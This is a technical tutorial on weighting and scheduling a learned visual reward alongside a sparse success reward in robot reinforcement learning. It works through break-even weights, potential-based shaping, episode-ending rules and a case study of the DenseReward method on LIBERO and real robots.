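# Combining a Learned Visual Reward with a Sparse Success Reward in Robot Learning: Choosing Weights and Decay Schedules

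## Two rewards for one task

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a number called the reward scores the outcome, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to collect more reward. In robotics, the simplest reward to write down is a success reward, which is 1 when the robot has completed the task and 0 otherwise. This reward is hard to get wrong, but a robot that starts out moving more or less at random may never reach the 1, which makes learning difficult. Researchers therefore often add a learned visual reward, a score that a model computes at every step (or nearly every step) from camera images, usually with a text instruction or a picture of the goal. This score provides frequent feedback from the start of training, but it is sometimes wrong, and a robot trained on both rewards can end up collecting the score without completing the task.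 Researchers must therefore decide how much weight to give the learned reward and whether to lower that weight during training.

A robot arm faces a closed drawer with the instruction "Open a drawer". The task comes from Meta-World, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks that also includes closing windows, pressing buttons and inserting pegs. (LIBERO, another simulated suite, has household manipulation tasks with written instructions. It is commonly used to test vision-language-action policies, which are pretrained models that turn images and an instruction into robot actions.) The table shows values the two rewards might take during an attempt. The success values follow from the definition, and the visual scores are invented for illustration.

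| Moment in the attempt | Success reward | Learned visual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arm at rest, drawer shut | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gripper near the handle | 0 | 0.4 |
| Gripper closed on the handle | 0 | 0.5 |
| Drawer half open | 0 | 0.7 |
| Drawer open | 1 | 0.9 |
| Gripper pulled back as if the drawer were open, drawer still shut | 0 | 0.6 |

The last row is a false positive, a high learned reward for a state that does not advance the task. A model that scores images mainly by gripper position gives this one a high reward because it resembles success. An arm that stays in this state is hovering. It receives 0.6 at every step and never touches the handle.

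### What the learning algorithm maximises

A policy is the rule that maps what the robot observes to an action; in practice it is a neural network. An episode is one attempt, from the moment the scene resets until the task is done or a time limit runs out, though in some set-ups the episode continues after success. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

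return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, opening the drawer after 100 steps adds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, to the return, while opening it after 50 steps adds about 0.61. A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state if the robot follows that policy from then on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

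With these definitions, a robot trained on the success reward alone learns little at first. Every return is exactly 0 until the first success, so the algorithm's estimate of the value function is flat or just noise, and the data give no reason to prefer moving towards the handle over moving away from it. If random motion opens the drawer in one episode out of 10,000, the chance of seeing no success in the first 1,000 episodes is about 90%.

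How much a policy can learn from one lucky success depends on the algorithm. SAC (soft actor-critic) is off-policy, meaning it can learn from steps that much older versions of the policy took. It stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is on-policy, meaning it learns from episodes the current policy has just produced. It then discards them, so a rare success soon drops out of the data.

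### Kinds of learned visual reward

The oldest method still in wide use is image-text similarity. CLIP, a pretrained vision-language model (VLM), has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for a sentence, and it is trained to make the vectors for matching images and captions similar. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the vector for the current camera image and the vector for the instruction. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos et al., 2023) used this reward to train a simulated humanoid from prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and a human rater judged that it fully learned five of the eight poses tried. The quality of the reward varied sharply with the model and the image. Kneeling succeeded only with the largest of four CLIP models (the other three gave 0%), and the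 success rate was 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera but 91% with more realistic textures. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja et al., 2023) compares the image with both the intended instruction and a set of other instructions, converts the similarities to a probability for the intended one, and gives a reward of 1 only when that probability passes a threshold.

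Other models learn to estimate progress from video. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on videos of experts doing the task, without any record of their actions. Given frames u and v of a video T frames long, the model learns to predict (v − u)/(T − 1), a temporal distance that is positive when frame v comes later than frame u and negative when it comes earlier. During reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is the predicted distance between the previous camera image and the current one, so an arm that pushes a half-open drawer shut again should earn a negative reward. VIP, an earlier related model, estimates how far a frame is from an image of the goal.

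A VLM that generates text can also score progress directly by estimating how complete the task looks in each image. GVL, a 2024 method, shuffles a video's frames and has the VLM work out their original order. Liu and colleagues found the VLM's outputs too inconsistent to make an effective reward.

The likelihood of frames under a video model can also serve as a reward, without any question to the model about the task. The model is trained on recordings of good behaviour to predict what comes next, and the robot earns more reward when the model assigns its camera images a higher probability. VIPER, as Baumli and colleagues summarise it, adds a bonus for varied behaviour to this log-likelihood. Liu and colleagues list reward hacking among the method's difficulties, meaning that a policy can raise the likelihood without doing what the videos show.

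### The weighted sum

The standard way to use both rewards is to add them at every step:

r = r_success + ρ · r_learned

The weight ρ sets how much one unit of visual score is worth relative to one success. Some papers put the coefficient on the success reward instead, as Liu and colleagues do with r = r_learned + α · r_success. Dividing by α gives the form above with ρ = 1/α. The two forms describe the same trade-off, because dividing every reward by the same positive number does not change which policies are best.

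The practice of adding a success reward to a learned visual reward dates from 2022 or earlier, when it was used in Minecraft. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, trained a CLIP-like model called MineCLIP on narrated YouTube videos of the game, used it to score the player's last 16 frames against the instruction, and added a binary success reward wherever the game could check completion. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, credit the sum to the two 2023 papers on CLIP rewards described above, but neither adds a success reward. Rocamonde and colleagues trained on CLIP similarity alone, and Baumli and colleagues used the true reward only for evaluation. Two Minecraft papers from 2023 continued the *MineDojo* approach. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, retrained the visual model so that its score would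 follow task completion more closely. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) gives the visual reward an explicit small weight by subtracting 21 from the MineCLIP score and multiplying the result by 0.005, then adds 1 when the agent obtains the target item.

In MineDojo, adding a visual reward to the success reward helped or hurt depending on the visual model. With the success reward alone, agents succeeded in at most 0.3% of test episodes on four tasks involving cows and sheep. With MineCLIP added, the rates were 83.5% for hunting a cow, 64.5% for milking one, 12.1% for shearing a sheep and 8.1% for hunting one. These are averages over only three training runs, and the standard deviation for milking was 37 points, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap on the cow tasks is far too wide to come from random seeds. When Fan and colleagues instead used the original CLIP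 model, which had never been trained on Minecraft footage, success fell to zero on all eight tasks with a checkable ending. These included fighting a spider, which agents had managed 47.8% of the time with the success reward alone.

### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Extra reward can change which behaviour earns the most. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. The bicycle now earns more by circling than by reaching the goal, because it collects the bonus again on every lap and doesn't lose it when heading away. Randløv and Alstrøm reported this behaviour in 1998. Their simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards the goal and not penalised for driving away, rode in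 circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

The remedy is to charge for moving away exactly what one pays for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this precise. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and for a step from state s to state s′ add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F then leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This is called potential-based shaping. For any added reward that depends on the step but does not have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which the addition changes the optimal policy. Another form may still preserve the optimal policies in a particular environment that the designer knows.

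The reason is a cancellation. Add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode that ends in state s_N, and each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the robot does next, so it cannot favour one policy over another, but the final term can. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives a case with two possible endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped reward is 1,000γ for the worthless ending and 100 + 10γ for the good one, so the worthless ending gets the higher shaped reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Grześ corrects this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, including when it ends because of a time limit.

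The conditions are that Φ depends only on the state, that F uses the same γ as the return, and that Φ is zero at the end of the episode. If γ = 1, every policy must also eventually reach an end state, after which no reward follows.

A raw similarity or progress score, added at each step, does not meet these conditions. Under the weighted sum, the hovering arm receives ρ × 0.6 for every step it hovers. If the same score were used as a potential, with γ = 0.99, the reward for each step of hovering would be ρ × (0.99 × 0.6 − 0.6), which is slightly negative, and the last step of the episode would subtract the 0.6 that the arm gained by moving there.

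No choice of potential Φ can reproduce the raw score S either. Suppose that γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = ρS(s′) for every step, with ρ > 0 and γ < 1. Wherever the robot can stand still, setting s′ = s gives Φ(s) = −ρS(s)/(1 − γ). Substituting this into the equation for a move between two such states gives S(s) = S(s′). The raw score is therefore potential-based shaping only if it is the same in every state the robot can move between, in which case it carries no information.

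Temporal-distance rewards come closer to potential-based shaping. Liu and colleagues relate theirs to it, using the negative of the remaining time to the goal as Φ, and an arm that stands still should earn about nothing. The match is inexact because the network makes a separate prediction for each adjacent pair of frames, and those predictions need not add up to the difference of a single function. The reward also omits the discount factor, and if an episode times out with the drawer half open, the robot keeps the reward it earned for that progress. Ambiguous images cause a different problem. A hand reaching for a drawer and a hand withdrawing from it can look identical in a single frame, so a model may give both the same score. If that score were a potential, the guarantee would still hold, because a potential may be any function of the state, but the score would be a poor guide and learning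 would be slower.

Anyone who has a visual score can thus shape with the difference, yet the weighted sum of raw scores remains common. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that, in robotics more widely, most successful applications have used simpler, direct shaping rewards that carry no such guarantee. On Meta-World, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *MARVL* that irrelevant actions often receive small but steady positive scores, which agents can accumulate without getting closer to finishing the task. With a raw score, whether opening the drawer is still the best policy depends on ρ, γ, and how long the arm can keep hovering.

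## Checking that finishing still pays more than hovering

A short calculation before training shows whether a given weight gives hovering a higher return than finishing. The inputs are the success reward R, the discount factor γ, the weight ρ, and h, the highest learned score the robot can hold without completing the task.

### The break-even weight

Suppose that completing the task pays R once and ends the episode, and that the arm could complete it on the next step. Doing so earns R. If the arm hovers instead, it earns ρh now, γρh one step later, γ²ρh after that, and so on without end:

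ρh(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ρh/(1 − γ)

Hovering earns more whenever ρh/(1 − γ) exceeds R, so the break-even weight is

(1 − γ)R/h

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and an illustrative h = 0.3, the break-even weight is 0.01/0.3, or about 0.033. At a weight of 0.05, each step of hovering earns only 0.015, but at this discount factor endless hovering is worth 100 times that, or 1.5, while finishing is worth 1. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers the break-even weight to 0.0033, so anyone who raises γ to help with a longer task should recalculate it.

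The distance to the goal doesn't affect the break-even weight if the arm collects the same score h on the way, because finishing and hovering then earn the same until the moment of success. Distance does matter if the arm must pass through lower scores. For example, if it must back off and spend 20 steps at a score of 0.1 before it can succeed, the break-even weight is 0.029. Risk can have a larger effect. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and a failed attempt ends the episode, trying is worth only pR on average, and the break-even weight shrinks in proportion. At p = 0.5 it is 0.017. A weight that is safe for a competent robot may therefore make hovering the better option for a half-trained one.

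### How the ending rule changes the sum

The same weight can be too high in one environment and harmless in another. In the table, g is the learned score of the finished state.

| What happens at success | Finishing earns | Hovering earns | Break-even weight | With γ = 0.99, R = 1, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R once, episode ends, no time limit | R | ρh/(1 − γ) | (1 − γ)R/h | 0.033 |
| R once, episode ends, 100 steps left | R | ρh(1 − γ¹⁰⁰)/(1 − γ) | (1 − γ)R/(h(1 − γ¹⁰⁰)) | 0.053 |
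| R once, episode continues | R + ρg/(1 − γ) | ρh/(1 − γ) | (1 − γ)R/(h − g); none if g ≥ h | 0.1 if g = 0.2 |
| R at every step while success holds | (R + ρg)/(1 − γ) | ρh/(1 − γ) | R/(h − g); none if g ≥ h | 3.3 if g = 0 |

A time limit makes hovering to the end less rewarding, but it doesn't remove the incentive to delay finishing. At a weight of 0.05, an arm that hovers for all of the last 100 steps earns 0.95, slightly less than if it had finished at once, but an arm that hovers for 99 steps and then finishes earns 1.32. Each step of delay adds ρh and loses (1 − γ)R, so delay increases the return at any weight above the original 0.033, however short the time limit. With γ = 1, delay increases the return at any positive weight.

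To delay like this, a policy needs information about how much time is left. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues show this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) with a problem in which an agent can stay put for no reward or jump into a trap. Jumping gives a reward of 1, but the trap then gives a reward of −1 per step, so the best plan is to jump just before time runs out. An agent can learn this if it observes the remaining time; otherwise, it can do no better than stay put. On a standard control task, an agent trained with γ = 1 and without observing the remaining time learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying alive.

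Whether the time limit matters depends on how the learning code handles the end of an episode. *Gymnasium* (2024), a widely used reinforcement learning interface, separates termination, when the robot reaches a state that ends the episode, from truncation, when time runs out. Many algorithms estimate the return from a step as its reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. At a termination they drop the second part, because no more reward can follow. At a truncation they should keep it, so that the robot learns as if the episode went on. Pardo and colleagues used this method to train a simulated hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million. They recommend the method for any task with no natural time limit. With code that does this, the break-even weight is 0.033 again, even if no training episode lasts longer than 100 steps.

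Environments that keep giving the success reward while the success condition holds can tolerate a much larger weight on the learned reward. Reaching success and staying there is then worth 100, while hovering at a learned score of 0.3 with a weight of 0.05 is worth 1.5. Even a robot that needs 400 steps to reach success, with no learned reward on the way, gets a higher return by going to the goal than by hovering. The sparse version of Meta-World in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) works this way, giving a reward of 1 whenever the simulator's success flag is true. Fu and colleagues also use Meta-World, with a weight of 0.05. At the same hovering score, that weight is well above break-even if success ends the episode, but far below it if the success reward continues.

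The ending rule should still fit the task. *AnyBody* (2025), a robot manipulation benchmark, runs its reaching task for a fixed time so that the arm learns to stay at the target instead of brushing past it. Its pushing task ends as soon as the object crosses a line. For intermediate goals, giving a reward at every step is a mistake. In *Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid must replace a light bulb and throw the old one away. The new bulb stays seated once the robot has put it in, so a reward for every step with a seated bulb would encourage the robot to wait for the episode to end instead of finishing the job. *Fiatlux* gives each completion bonus only once.

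### Sign and offset

Adding a constant to every learned score does not change how policies rank in a task that never ends, because every policy gains the same total. Where episodes can end, longer ones receive the constant more times. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, connect this to the shaping theorem. Adding c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), which is safe only if the potential becomes zero at the end of the episode. That would require a final reward of c/(1 − γ), the total the constant would have added had the episode gone on forever, and a simple offset omits it.

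A score that is always positive therefore rewards the robot for prolonging the episode, while one that is always negative penalizes it for every step. Zhou and colleagues found that similarity scores can stay negative even while an expert completes the task. Their method passes the score through a sigmoid, which outputs values between 0 and 1, so every step gives a positive reward and the robot has an incentive to continue instead of ending early.

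Since a negative score makes hovering expensive, subtracting a constant is a tempting fix. Subtracting 1 turns the hovering score of 0.3 into −0.7. At a weight of 0.05, hovering forever then earns −3.5, and finishing beats it easily. But suppose that knocking the object off the table ends the episode without a penalty, for a return of 0. Success n steps away, with the same score on the way, is worth

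4.5 × 0.99ⁿ − 3.5

This is negative for any n above 25, so from further away the best policy is to knock the object off immediately. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias.

A penalty for failure removes the incentive to fail if it exceeds the total penalty for hovering forever, here 3.5. Letting the episode run on after a failure also works, because the robot then keeps collecting negative reward. In a ladder-climbing task, Bushuyeu and colleagues assign a weight of −200 to a fall that ends the episode and 500 to success. Another option is to choose the sign of the learned reward to suit the task. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) restricts learned rewards to negative values in a landing task, where ending usually means success, and uses positive values in two tasks with a fixed number of steps.

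Offsets can also make a poor reward model look good. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied imitation learning, where the reward comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell an expert's steps from the robot's. When the goal is to stay upright for as long as possible, any strictly positive reward encourages the right behavior, whatever the discriminator has learned. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this problem with a three-state environment in which the agent can either move back and forth until time runs out or end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in bias toward long or short episodes does well in one and badly in the other. A similar check for a visual reward is to replace the score with its average and train again. If the robot does equally well, its performance comes from the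 offset rather than from how the score varies between images.

Kostrikov and colleagues remove the bias by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of leaving it at zero. For a visual score, the equivalent is to keep giving the final image's score as a reward from then on. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried giving the infinite sum of their learned rewards all at once when the episode ends, which is equivalent in theory but trained much less stably.

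### Paying for the change in score

The reward at each step can instead be the change in the score S. Over an episode, the intermediate scores then cancel, as potentials do in shaping, and the total is the last score minus the first, S_N − S₀. A robot that stands still or returns to where it started therefore gets no net reward from the score. Discounting makes this slightly inexact, because a rise counts for more than an equal fall that comes after it. The table shows an arm that swings between two poses scoring 0.2 and 0.6, one step each way, starting from the lower one, with a weight of 1 and γ = 0.99.

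| Reward for each step | One lap | Endless laps |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the pose just reached | 0.798 | 40.1 |
| Change in score, S′ − S | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Potential-based shaping, γS′ − S | −0.004 | −0.20 |
| Change in score, rises only | 0.4 | 20.1 |

With potential-based shaping, the endless total is minus the score of the starting pose, as for any policy that continues forever from there, so looping gains nothing. The plain change splits into two parts:

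S′ − S = (γS′ − S) + (1 − γ)S′

The bracketed term is potential-based shaping, and the rest is the raw score at a hundredth of the weight. The plain change is therefore not exactly safe, but a weight that would be far too large for the raw score may do no harm here.

Raw scores can make a loop worthwhile even if the way back earns nothing. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, an expert goes from one state to a second and then to the goal. An imitator makes the first move, goes back for no reward, and makes the first move again before finishing. At γ = 0.99, this detour lowers the discounted return only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the final move. In their example, it is 63% with a discriminator trained to convergence.

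Several recent robot systems reward the plain change. Bushuyeu and colleagues use the change in distances measured in the simulator, and *Grana* (2026) uses the change in a learned model's progress estimates. On real robots that assemble earphones and cook eggs, *FlowDPG* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) rewards the change in learned progress and adds a fixed bonus for each new stage and a reward for overall success. The bonus makes completing a stage worthwhile even where the progress score has almost stopped rising.

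One reason to leave out the discount factor is that the exact form can penalize slow progress. Müller and Kudenko show that an improvement smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential earns a negative reward. An arm whose score climbs evenly from 0.2 to 0.9 over 100 steps gains 0.007 per step, so with γ = 0.99 it receives negative rewards once the score passes about 0.69. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes the early feedback misleading.

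*ViStep-RL* (2026) directly compares two rewards for visual agents, which are vision-language models that carry out long tasks from images. The model completed 25.8% of tasks when its reward was the change in potential and 22.6% when its reward was the potential itself at every step. On a second test set, the rates were 15.5% and 12.0%. The 95% interval for the first gain is 1.0 to 5.6 percentage points, so the advantage is probably real but may be small. The experiment did not involve robot arms.

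#### What breaks the cancellation

The changes cancel only if a fall in the score subtracts as much reward as the rise added. Rewarding only the rises brings back most of the incentive to loop, as the last row of the table shows. Clipping each change to between −0.1 and 0.1 also fails, because an arm can climb in four steps of 0.1, drop 0.4 in one step, and gain about 0.3 per loop. Any squashing function that shrinks large changes more than small ones has the same flaw. Squashing the score before taking the difference is safe, because the squashed score still depends only on the state.

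Prediction errors can also reward hovering. If a model always gives the same image the same score, its errors cancel around a loop. They may not cancel if the model predicts the change directly from two frames. If it overestimates progress by a constant b per step, standing still earns b per step, and b replaces h in the break-even formula. Random noise averages out when the reward is the plain change in score, but not when only increases are rewarded. In that case, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each image's score would earn a motionless arm about 0.028 per step. The break-even weight would then be about 0.35 if success gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

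*RARM* (2026) avoids loops by giving reward only when estimated progress reaches a new high for the episode. Repeat visits earn nothing, but losing progress isn't penalized either. Bushuyeu and colleagues point out that under such a rule their robot could carry the old bulb almost to the crate, drop it, and keep nearly full credit. They use the rule only for height on the ladder, where a fall has its own penalty. The rule also makes the reward depend on the episode's past maximum, which isn't available to a policy that receives only the current image.

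Even when the changes cancel, the final score S_N remains. Shaping theory requires the designer to remove it, but *Tev* (2026), on training language-model agents, keeps it on purpose. Its learning algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task and learns nothing if they all fail with equal reward. In a test of 192 attempts, every success reward was 0. With the final progress score added at weight λ, a successful attempt earns 1 + λ and a failed one at most λ, so any success earns more than any failure. But a policy that sometimes succeeds can still earn less on average than one that never does. At λ = 1, a policy that always stops at 90% progress averages 0.9, while one that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.8. At λ = 0.5, the policy that sometimes succeeds averages more, 0.6 to 0.45.

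### A wrong optimum or a stuck policy

A robot may hover because hovering earns the most under the weighted sum, or because it has never discovered that finishing earns more, so hovering alone does not prove that the weight is too high. To distinguish the two cases, one can compare the discounted return from hovering with that of a successful trajectory that starts near the state where the robot hovers. The trajectory can come from a demonstration or a scripted controller. Both calculations need to use the training reward and treat time limits as the learning code does.

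If hovering earns more than any success the robot could manage, the policy that maximizes reward is the wrong one, and longer training or better exploration will only make the robot hover more reliably. Fixing this requires changing the total reward by setting the visual reward's weight below break-even, rewarding the change in score, changing the rule for ending episodes, or combining an offset with a penalty for failure.

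If finishing earns more, the robot is stuck in a local optimum, where every small change in behaviour lowers its return but a large one would raise it. Lowering the weight does little as long as the training data contain no success, because everything the robot has tried earns only learned reward, and multiplying that reward by 0.1 doesn't change how those behaviours rank. (SAC also adds a bonus for random behaviour, so a lower weight may lead to somewhat more exploration.) The robot needs experience of success, from demonstrations, from starting positions close to the goal, or from another policy. When their arm got stuck beside a closed door, Fu and colleagues alternated control between the original agent and a second one trained only on the success reward.

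Potential-based shaping corrects a wrong optimum, but it does not help a stuck policy escape. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) proves that, for basic forms of value learning, shaping has the same effect as starting from different value estimates. A misleading potential therefore still directs early exploration to the wrong place. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, found that methods which guarantee an unchanged optimum often did worse on simulated robot tasks than training on the added reward alone. Experts had carefully engineered those added rewards, so the result may not carry over to image scores, but it shows that a correct optimum is not enough for good learning.

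Even when finishing earns the most reward, the margin can be too small for the agent to learn to finish. *CaPtain* (2026) trains an agent that operates a robot through a limited number of requests and must call a finish command when the task is done. Late in training, the agent still solved about 65% of tasks, but the share it solved and properly finished fell from about 60% to 44%. After solving a task, it kept measuring and checking until its requests ran out. Finishing earned more, but a missed finish still earned a reward of 0.25, the penalty for extra requests was capped, and the value network rated every state after success at about 1, so the agent got almost no signal that it should stop. The paper suggests using a separate learning target for the decision to finish.

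## Putting the two rewards on a common scale

A weight of 0.05 can make the learned reward negligible or overwhelming, because the total reward added over an episode also depends on the score's range and how often the robot receives the score. The table shows the most that four kinds of score could add over a 500-step episode at that weight, before discounting. A success is worth 1 in every row.

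| Learned reward | Scores per episode | Largest total at weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 100, every step | 500 | 2,500 |
| Between 0 and 1, every step | 500 | 25 |
| Between 0 and 1, every fifth step | 100 | 5 |
| Change in a progress estimate between 0 and 1, every step | 500 | 0.05 |

*Return-based Scaling* (2021) describes the same effect in Atari games, where total scores differ by many orders of magnitude because reward sizes, reward frequencies and episode lengths all differ. The same rewards may also need a different scale under a different discount factor, because discounting shrinks late rewards more than early ones. At γ = 0.99, a success reward of 1 on the last of 500 steps adds only 0.0066 to the return from the start, while learned reward that arrives early keeps nearly all its value.

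*IG-RFT* (2026), a method for fine-tuning VLA policies, addresses this by spreading the success reward over the whole attempt. Each of the T steps in a successful attempt earns 1/T, so the undiscounted total is always 1. At γ = 0.99, a 500-step success has a discounted return of about 0.20 from the first step. These rewards can be computed only after the attempt ends. *IG-RFT* then adds a weighted, potential-based reward for subtasks.

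Multiplying both rewards by the same number leaves the best policies unchanged, but it can affect how well a neural network learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) points out that large, sparse rewards can saturate a network and slow its learning, and that researchers often multiply rewards by 0.1 for this reason. So it is usually safer to keep the success reward at 1 and shrink the learned reward than to raise the success reward to 100.

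### Measure, bound, then cap

The first step is to record the learned score on early rollouts, before it influences training, and note its minimum, maximum, and average, along with the number of scores per episode. Early rollouts alone understate the range because the robot has not yet reached the highest-scoring states, so a few demonstrations are needed to cover them.

The scale can also drift during training. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) combined a 0-or-1 task reward with a dense bonus for exploration and tried fixed multipliers of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on the bonus. None worked well, because the size of the bonus changed over the course of training. The method that replaced them normalises the bonus, keeps a running mean m of it, and sets the reward for success to

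η · m/(1 − γ)

The fraction is the return from collecting the average bonus forever, so η = 1 makes one success worth that much. This is the same break-even condition as before, but with the average score in place of the best score the robot can sustain. Scores from a frozen visual model drift less than an exploration bonus, because the model gives the same image the same score throughout training and only the mix of images changes. Measuring the average once is therefore easier to justify for a frozen model.

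The second step is to bound the score, most simply by mapping the measured range linearly onto 0 to 1 and clipping values outside it. If the upper limit is too low, clipping can remove differences the robot needs to learn from. In the drawer example, random motion might never score above 0.5. Clipping there would give a closed drawer with the gripper on its handle the same score as an open one, so the robot would have no reason to pull. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) describes the same problem in Atari games, where clipping rewards can produce qualitatively different behaviour. Using a high percentile of the demonstration scores as the upper limit helps avoid this and keeps a single misjudged image from setting the scale.

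The third step is to choose a budget B, the most that the learned reward may add over a whole episode. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and the robot receives it N times, the weight is

ρ = B/N

If the weighted visual reward can total at most B over an episode, and B is no larger than the success reward, a failed episode cannot earn more than a successful one, before discounting. With visual scores between 0 and 1 at each of 500 steps, B = 1 gives a weight of 0.002.

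### DenseReward's episode budget

Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) set their weight by this arithmetic in *DenseReward*. Their reward model is a fine-tuned VLM with 4 billion parameters. It takes the instruction, the current image and two earlier images, and outputs a progress score between 0 and 1. To train it on failures, Fang and colleagues produced them in simulation by switching off collision avoidance, shifting the grasp target so that the gripper closed on air, or disturbing the arm in transit until it dropped the object. The training labels rise as the attempt advances and decay after it goes wrong. The dataset also includes recordings from three other sources and holds 26,579 episodes in total.

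On the evaluation set, *DenseReward*'s scores were off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.230 for the best competing model. Leaving out the failures raised its error to 0.131. The comparison favours *DenseReward* because the labels follow its own scheme. On real-robot recordings, its error was 0.259. The prompt instructs the model to lower the score when motion stops, but the labelled failure types don't include an arm waiting beside the goal.

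In simulation, Fang and colleagues used PPO to fine-tune π0, a VLA policy, on LIBERO. The policy acts in chunks of C = 5 steps, and the reward model scores the scene once per chunk. With T_max as the maximum episode length, the combined reward is

r = r_success + (C/T_max) · r_learned

An episode has at most T_max/C chunks and no score exceeds 1, so the weighted learned reward can total at most 1. If T_max is 500, the robot receives up to 100 scores, each with a weight of 0.01. The table compares three episodes under this weight.

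| Episode | Undiscounted return | Return at γ = 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers at 0.9 for all 100 chunks and fails | 0.9 | 0.175 |
| Succeeds at chunk 40, with scores rising evenly to 1 | 1.2 | 0.196 |
| Hovers at 0.9 for 99 chunks, then succeeds | 1.9 | 0.182 |

The budget works as intended in the first column, where success earns more than the failed hover. It does not stop the robot from delaying success, which earns the most when there is no discounting. LIBERO gives 1 when the episode ends in success and 0 at every other step, according to RLinf's *RL with LIBERO Benchmarks*, the documentation for the training framework that Fang and colleagues used. A robot that finishes early therefore loses the remaining scores.

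With discounting, success at chunk 40 is worth slightly more than hovering. The comparison favors hovering because the arm scores 0.9 from its first chunk. For an arm that could finish within the next chunk, the break-even weight is (1 − γ⁵)/0.9, or about 0.054, and the actual weight of 0.01 is less than a fifth of that. At γ = 0.999, break-even falls to 0.0055, so 0.01 is too high. The budget keeps the weight below break-even if T_max exceeds roughly h/(1 − γ), where h is the hovering score. For h = 0.9, that means episodes longer than 90 steps at γ = 0.99, or 900 steps at γ = 0.999.

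Fang and colleagues report "competitive or improved performance" on LIBERO compared with PPO on the success reward alone. They evaluated each checkpoint on 500 trials, so the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points at a success rate of 50% and 3 points at 90%. Small gaps between the curves are therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Their ablations vary the reward model's training data and the number of past images, but not the weight. The result is evidence that a budget of one success does little harm in this setting, but it provides almost no evidence about whether half or twice that budget would work better.

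#### Ten trials on a real robot

The real-robot experiments used a different algorithm, DSRL, which leaves π0 frozen and trains a small policy to choose the noise from which π0 generates its actions. After about 20 training rollouts, DSRL stacked cups in 60% of trials alone and 80% with the learned reward. After about 10 rollouts on a second task, putting a ball in a basket, it succeeded in 40% of trials alone and 70% with the learned reward.

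Each rate comes from ten trials, so the differences are two and three extra successes. The 95% intervals (by Wilson's method) overlap widely:

| Task | DSRL alone | With the learned reward | Chance of a gap this large if the reward had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack the cups | 6/10 (31–83%) | 8/10 (49–94%) | 63% |
| Put ball in basket | 4/10 (17–69%) | 7/10 (40–89%) | 37% |
| Both tasks pooled | 10/20 | 15/20 | 19% |

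The last column uses a two-sided Fisher's exact test. Reliably detecting a true rise from 60% to 80% would take roughly 80 trials per method. Repeated trials of one trained policy also don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. The gains may well be real, but these data are not enough to establish them.

They also do not show that the success reward would have fallen short given more time. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced DSRL, used only a 0-or-1 reward. On a real arm, DSRL raised π0's success at turning on a toaster from 5 to 18 out of 20 attempts after 80 training episodes. The learned reward may mainly reduce the number of rollouts needed, which would still be valuable on a physical robot.

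### A cost for every unfinished chunk

On the real robot, Fang and colleagues did not use the budget. Their reward for each unfinished chunk was

r = −1 + r_learned

and on the chunk that completes the task they dropped the −1. A chunk with a score of 0.2 thus costs 0.8, and one with a score of 0.9 costs 0.1. Since no score exceeds 1, an unfinished chunk can never earn a positive reward.

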